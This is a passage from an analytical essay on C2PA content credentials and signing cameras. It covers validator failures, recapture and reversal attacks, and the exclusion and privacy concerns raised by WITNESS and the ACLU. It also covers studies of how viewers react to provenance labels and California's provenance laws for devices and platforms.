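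Golaszewski and colleagues used the Nikon case to test how validators handle a revoked certificate. They checked Horshack's AI image with two validators that C2PA's programme had certified. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and the test to "over six months later", which is impossible in a paper dated 23 April 2026. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) dates Nikon's own notice to the week before 22 September 2025, and a September revocation would fit the six months. PetaPixel had already warned that Nikon's decision would not fully solve the problem until the validation tools changed as well.

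C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The specification allows only one method, in which the validator queries an online service about a particular certificate and so may reveal what the viewer is looking at. It forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA chose the wrong method, since a viewer can check a downloaded list on her own device without telling anyone. Apple's system works with such lists.

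The protection of location data can also fail. A GPS position inside a signed C2PA assertion is protected, but the standard lets a device leave parts of the file outside the image hash, partly so that people can remove sensitive details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in one of these unprotected parts. When the team changed the location in a Pixel photograph, the ProofMode validator displayed the false position without detecting the change.

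Genuine files can also stop validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential that fails after a year is unsuitable for those records.

These defects are serious. The team says that accepting revoked certificates defeats every one of C2PA's security goals, which is true for a photograph signed with a compromised key. But this kind of analysis identifies possible attacks without measuring how often they happen. A news desk could reduce some of the risk itself by running more than one validator and asking the photographer for the original file.

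### Repairs to the standard

According to the abstract of the full study by Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (January 2026) adopted some of the team's proposals. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

Version 2.3 also lets a device obtain a signing certificate that reflects how secure its signing environment is. A phone that signs inside protected hardware can have a higher assurance level than a camera that signs in ordinary software, and a validator can show viewers the difference. Young and colleagues report that C2PA's conformance programme now defines and enforces these levels. They recommend that validators show the public only high-confidence results, or at least clearly distinguish the weaker ones. They also recommend that trust-list maintainers update their lists after security incidents.

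Golaszewski and colleagues have a much lower opinion of the programme. They found that it certified products largely on the manufacturers' own reports, without examining the source code, and that it set no security requirements for validators. The full study covered an early version of the programme (0.1), which may explain part of the disagreement. The two teams also examined different things, since assurance levels describe the signing device and many of the failures occurred in the software used to check signatures. Protecting the key would not have been enough to stop the Nikon forgery either, because the camera itself signed the image.

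Even if a camera's key is well protected, its signatures may not stay secure for the life of the camera, because researchers can find weaknesses in the cryptography. SHA-1 was once a standard hash function for digital signatures, but in 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A signature on the SHA-1 hash of one file would also be valid for the other. A camera therefore needs a way to change its key and signature scheme. A website operator can replace both fairly quickly, but photographers may use a camera for ten years or more, and a key fixed in its hardware stays there unless the designers provided a way to replace it. If the scheme failed during that time, a forger could sign pictures as that camera.

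### Recapture and staged scenes

A forger can get a fake signed without breaking the cryptography by displaying it on a good screen and photographing it with a signing camera. In this attack, called recapture, the sensor, key and clock all work correctly, and the validator correctly accepts the signature. Recapture can also give an old picture a new date. If someone uses a signing phone in 2026 to photograph a print from 2023, the signed time will be accurate for the new photograph but badly misleading about when the event happened.

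InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Reference Image as soon as Apple published the design. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have checked for photos of screens for some time, but that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud model does. A model that checks only whether the data came from a real Apple sensor would pass a photo of a screen taken with an Apple camera.

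Sony's cameras can address some of these cases by recording depth information at the moment of capture. The company's Camera Verify service uses this information to judge whether the lens faced a three-dimensional scene or a flat image. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, not video. A flat result needs interpretation, since a photographer may have a good reason to photograph a document or a poster. The depth check is a kind of detection that infers something about the scene from measurements, and it can be wrong. But a forger now has to produce false depth readings as well as a convincing image, which is harder than photographing a monitor.

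No sensor can detect whether a scene was staged. Rechsteiner writes that a reference image proves where the picture came from, not that its subject is genuine. Apple calls its guarantee "semantic authenticity", which slightly overstates it, since the company defines the term as showing faithfully what the sensor captured.

Investigators usually check for staging by comparing footage from other witnesses, such as a second photographer who recorded the same street from another corner. Signed pictures with narrow time bounds could make that comparison much stronger. However, Apple's privacy protection removes part of this benefit because it prevents outsiders from telling whether two reference images came from the same phone. Ten signed pictures of an explosion might come from ten independent witnesses or from one person walking around a film set.

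## Genuine photographs and video without a signature

Much real footage will never carry a signature from the moment of recording. Nobody can add one to archive footage later, and many people filming today have no device that signs. Platforms also remove signatures from files. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may start to doubt everything without one, including recordings by people who could not sign or had good reason not to.

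### Why real recordings arrive unsigned

An archive can attach a credential today to an old photograph, such as one from 1975. Young and colleagues describe this as adding provenance retroactively, through the signer's statements about the picture's origin. The credential shows that the archive vouches for the file, but it can't show that a camera recorded the scene in 1975.

Many new recordings also lack signatures. Most older and cheaper phones don't sign, and Apple's signing mode is off by default even on the expensive phones that have it. Other people own rooted or jailbroken phones, which have had the manufacturer's restrictions removed. Designers of signing systems have reason to reject these phones, because the owner could alter a picture before the phone signs it. WITNESS (2020) compares this to Pokémon Go, which stopped working on rooted phones to protect the integrity of the game.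 That locked out millions of players in the Global South, many of whom used such phones out of necessity. The secure hardware that Microsoft's researchers want in cameras could easily exclude people in the same way.

Some people could sign their footage but choose not to. WITNESS reports that harassment has driven people in Rio de Janeiro from their homes after they were identified as having filmed police violence. Someone in that position may want her video to circulate with as little information attached as possible.

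Many signed files also lose their signatures on the way to the viewer. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip C2PA credentials. Platforms have some good reasons for removing metadata, and *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) cites a study of Facebook doing so for privacy. But removing metadata to hide a user's home address can also delete the signature a photographer could use to show that a photo is genuine.

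Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a signal's durability as the probability that software can still recover the signal after the changes a file is likely to undergo on a particular route, given that the signal was readable at the start. A manifest's durability may be near 1 when a file passes between two newsrooms that both support C2PA, and 0 if someone takes a screenshot.

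### WITNESS's dilemmas and the 2025 warning

WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* appeared in December 2019, when signing was mostly confined to specialist apps. It sets out 14 dilemmas, drawn from interviews with the companies building the tools and with forensic experts, lawyers and human rights workers. The companies told WITNESS that they wanted people to have the option of adding proof. WITNESS worried that regulators or the public would come to expect the tick (checkmark), turning the option into an obligation.

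The first dilemma is who can take part. A company called Amber was building its signing tool into American police body cameras. An officer's footage of a protest would then come with proof that it was unaltered, while a protester's footage of the same moment would not. The dilemma about older and niche hardware raises the same problem for anyone whose device the tools do not support.

The second dilemma is surveillance. The data that make a recording easier to verify can also help the authorities find the person who made it, and in some places it is dangerous even to be caught with a verification app. WITNESS also feared that viewers might take a tick as an endorsement, or believe a false caption because the video above it was real. In its 2020 article, the organisation added that viewers might be suspicious of unmarked items simply because they appeared near marked ones.

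Courts in most jurisdictions have set a fairly low bar for admitting photographs and video as evidence. If judges start to expect forensic proof, people with the least money and technical help will struggle most to provide it.

WITNESS made these predictions to influence designs that were still unfinished. By March 2025, it had concluded that universal provenance was impossible and that people should prepare for a digital world split between media with verifiable provenance and media without it. Old recordings would stay online, and millions of people could use open-source AI tools that did not comply with any disclosure rule. WITNESS described three harms to prevent: an editor trusting one journalist's picture over another's only because of the equipment, a court dismissing evidence of abuses because it lacked cryptographic metadata, and a platform forcing critics of the powerful to choose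 between visibility and safety.

One of its safeguards is that provenance should record how someone made a piece of media, not who made it. A credential could then state that a phone camera recorded a video and that an editor blurred two faces, without identifying the person who made it. Apple follows the same principle by putting the same signature on every customer's pictures. *The Birthmark Standard* proposes another privacy-preserving design, which combines secure camera hardware with a blockchain run by a consortium.

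Hiding the photographer's identity makes a picture harder to judge, because viewers often go by its source. If the credential names no person, they have to rely on the device maker instead. A news agency that wants its name on a picture can still add it, so the rule works best as a limit on what anyone may demand. The rule also can't bind a government. WITNESS warns that states could pass laws requiring personal details in provenance records, and considers the risk of misuse significant even with safeguards in place.

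### The ACLU's objections

Gillmor and Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reject the approach more completely and call content authentication technologies futile. They ask what an editor should do with a picture signed by an image-editing program that "a creative kid wrote at home". The editor can't tell whether the child keeps the signing key secret or signs only honest edits, so she will trust only large vendors such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. Gillmor and Stanley call the result an oligopoly over journalistic media.

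C2PA's rules weaken this objection, since the standard is open and validators may let users accept extra certificate issuers. But few viewers will change that setting, so the default trust list will determine what most people see.

Their second objection concerns privacy during editing. A witness to police brutality might want to hear the police account before revealing that she has a video. If "trusted" editing happens on the servers of a company that regularly complies with law enforcement requests, the police might see the video first. Gillmor and Stanley also ask whether footage of official abuse will be dismissed as untrusted if it comes from people in poorer countries or neighbourhoods who don't have the latest devices. WITNESS's concern about exclusion is similar.

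They would rather people judged a picture by its context: who posted it, whether that person has a reason to lie, and whether anyone disputes it. They point out that newspapers and courts have kept using photographs through decades of Photoshop, largely by relying on such judgements. This is good advice for editors and lawyers, who have time to ask. It helps much less with a video from an unknown account in a closed-off city, where a signature would be most valuable. Context can also lead people to doubt a genuine picture, as happened to Erfan Kouchari in Tehran, whose critics distrusted the outlet he worked for.

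### When distrusting an unsigned picture is a mistake

If most honest people sign their pictures, it seems reasonable to be more suspicious of the rest. Take 10,000 images, of which 8,000 are real and 2,000 are fake, and assume that no fake carries a camera's signature. The chance that an unsigned image is real depends on how many of the real ones reach the viewer with a signature:

| Real images that arrive signed | Unsigned real images | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned image is real |
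|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Half | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| Nine in ten | 800 | 2,000 | 29% |

If *r* is the share of images that are real and *s* the share of real images that arrive signed, the chance that an unsigned image is real is *r*(1 − *s*) / (*r*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *r*). As signing spreads, *s* rises and this chance falls, so general suspicion of unsigned images becomes more justified.

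Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images come from a region where nobody owns a signing device, and that 800 of them are real, the same proportion as everywhere else. Photographers outside the region sign everything. Nine in ten real images are then signed, as in the bottom row, and a viewer who treats all 2,800 unsigned images alike will give each a 29% chance of being real. That figure is wrong for images from the region, because their photographers could not have signed them. The correct figure is still 80% for those images and zero for unsigned images from anywhere else.

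To avoid the mistake, she needs to know that the picture came from the region. A forger can also claim to have an old phone. If all 2,000 fakes came with that story, only 800 of the 2,800 images attributed to the region would be real, and the chance that the picture is real would be back to 29%. The photographer's explanation needs support from something a forger can't easily supply, such as a second witness or a landmark that investigators can match to a map.

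A missing signature is weaker evidence of fakery when signatures are often stripped before images reach the viewer. If cameras sign 90% of real images and half of those signatures survive, only 45% of real images arrive signed. In a set of 8,000 real images and 2,000 unsigned fakes, 6,400 images would then arrive unsigned, and 4,400 of those (69%) would be real. On a platform that strips every signature, a missing one is no evidence of fakery.

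### How viewers react to credentials and labels

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain reacted to provenance records. The team included researchers from Adobe and the BBC, both of which helped to found C2PA. Each participant saw nine posts with images or videos in an imitation Twitter feed. They rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it, then rated the same posts again with C2PA-style records added.

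About half the participants saw some records marked "incomplete" or "invalid". A record was incomplete if its chain had a gap, for example because someone had used editing software that doesn't support C2PA. It was invalid if someone had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these terms to them, because platforms often introduce labels without explanation.

For items that matched their claims, trust rose by 0.19 points when the record was complete and valid, but fell by 0.53 points when it was incomplete and by 1.14 when it was invalid. These warnings also lowered belief in the accurate claims, by 0.45 and 1.24 points respectively. Feng and colleagues conclude that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. The result for incomplete records is less secure than the sample size suggests, because it rests on a single news article.

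The experiment also found a small contrast effect. Items with valid provenance records gained 0.08 points more trust when other items in the feed had faulty records. But every post in the second round had a provenance indicator, so the study did not test how people treat a picture with no credential.

Research on warnings and AI labels offers some clues about how people judge unmarked items. Earlier work summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, the others seem more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. This is called the implied truth effect. The paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing.

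*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Less is known about pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one earlier image experiment used only misleading AI-made images, so it could not show how labels affect harmless AI images or false posts illustrated with real photographs.

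A warning on some items seems to make unmarked items look more genuine. A camera credential is closer to an endorsement, and it might make unmarked items look less genuine, as WITNESS predicted. In a feed that uses both, these effects would oppose each other, and none of these experiments measured which is stronger.

One proposed remedy is neutral wording, such as "no record available" in place of "unverified". Young and colleagues want the industry to agree on ways to display results that keep people from discrediting real media that lacks provenance, and to teach the public what the results mean. However, Feng and colleagues tried 18 versions of their indicator, with different icons and names, and found no significant differences in trust or belief. They did not vary the message for a missing record, so better wording may still help. But the implied truth effect persisted after an explanation,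 which is a reason not to expect too much from new wording.

### Making a real photograph look synthetic

In a reversal attack, as Young and colleagues call it, someone uses the labelling system to make real media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear real. Suppose a photograph shows a minister at a meeting he denies attending. One of his supporters opens it in an AI editing tool, retouches a patch of wall and reposts the result. The tool accurately records the use of AI. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, the minister has an official-looking reason to dismiss the photograph and so benefits from the liar's dividend.

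The spoofing that worries Kherraz needs no visible change to the image. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a simple method in which someone feeds a real image into an AI system that returns it unaltered except for the watermark. The privacy edit to Ro Khanna's family photograph shows that the same confusion can arise innocently.

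Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that the AI had changed the wall but not the minister. If the attacker deletes the manifest, which holds this detailed record, and leaves the watermark, the viewer may learn only that an AI tool handled the file. A photographer can answer the attack by publishing a signed original, but only if they took it with a signing camera, so reversal attacks are most dangerous for unsigned genuine media.

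### Recovering a lost manifest

When a picture was signed but its manifest has been stripped, Microsoft's researchers favour recovering the manifest through a watermark, an identifier hidden in the pixels that a validator uses to find a stored copy. Young and colleagues accept a result as high-confidence only if the validator validates the attached manifest or recovers a valid one through a watermark. They rule out fingerprints for this purpose.

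Recovery has weaknesses. The stored manifest contains the hash of the original file, which will not match a recompressed copy, so the viewer has to rely on the watermark to link the two. A public watermark reader also invites "oracle attacks", in which someone repeatedly tests altered images to learn how to defeat the watermark. Somebody has to run the online stores for as long as the pictures matter, and Young and colleagues say that the best way to organise them needs more research. A watermark designed to survive reposting is also hard to remove, which can endanger a photographer who needs anonymity. Recovery doesn't help with pictures that never had a manifest.

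### California's duties on platforms and device makers

California requires some of these remedies by law. The Assembly committee summarises the state's plan as labelling all AI-generated content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently online.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. For any device first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028, the maker must give users the option to include hidden data on the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and the device must embed these data by default. The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. This section of the bill does not require a cryptographic signature, although a manufacturer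 that follows C2PA would add one.

The bill also placed duties on platforms, but a second law replaced that part before it took effect. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), approved on 30 September 2026, large platforms must do the following from 1 January 2027:

- detect provenance data in the content they distribute;
- show users whether those data identify the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device;
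- let users inspect the data, on the platform, through a link or by download;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or signatures, as far as is technically feasible.

"Large" means more than two million unique monthly users, and the definition includes search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services as well as social media. A third law, SB 1000, took effect the same day. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it revises the definitions and the duties of AI providers but does not change the section on cameras.

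The rules partly adopt WITNESS's distinction between how a photograph or video was made and who made it. Platforms must let users inspect certain data, but these exclude anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. Platforms also have no duty to keep or display personal information.

The platform rules could sharply reduce stripping, which would help photographers who already sign. They can't stop a user from taking a screenshot, and they cover only data that comply with widely adopted specifications or interoperate with them. Apple's Reference Image uses the company's own method, so platforms may be free to ignore it.

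The camera rule will work slowly because it doesn't cover models already on sale before 2028. It will also raise the share of real pictures that carry a record, which will make people more suspicious of the rest. If an honest person is still using a 2027 phone in 2032, strangers will have more reason to ask why her video has no credential.
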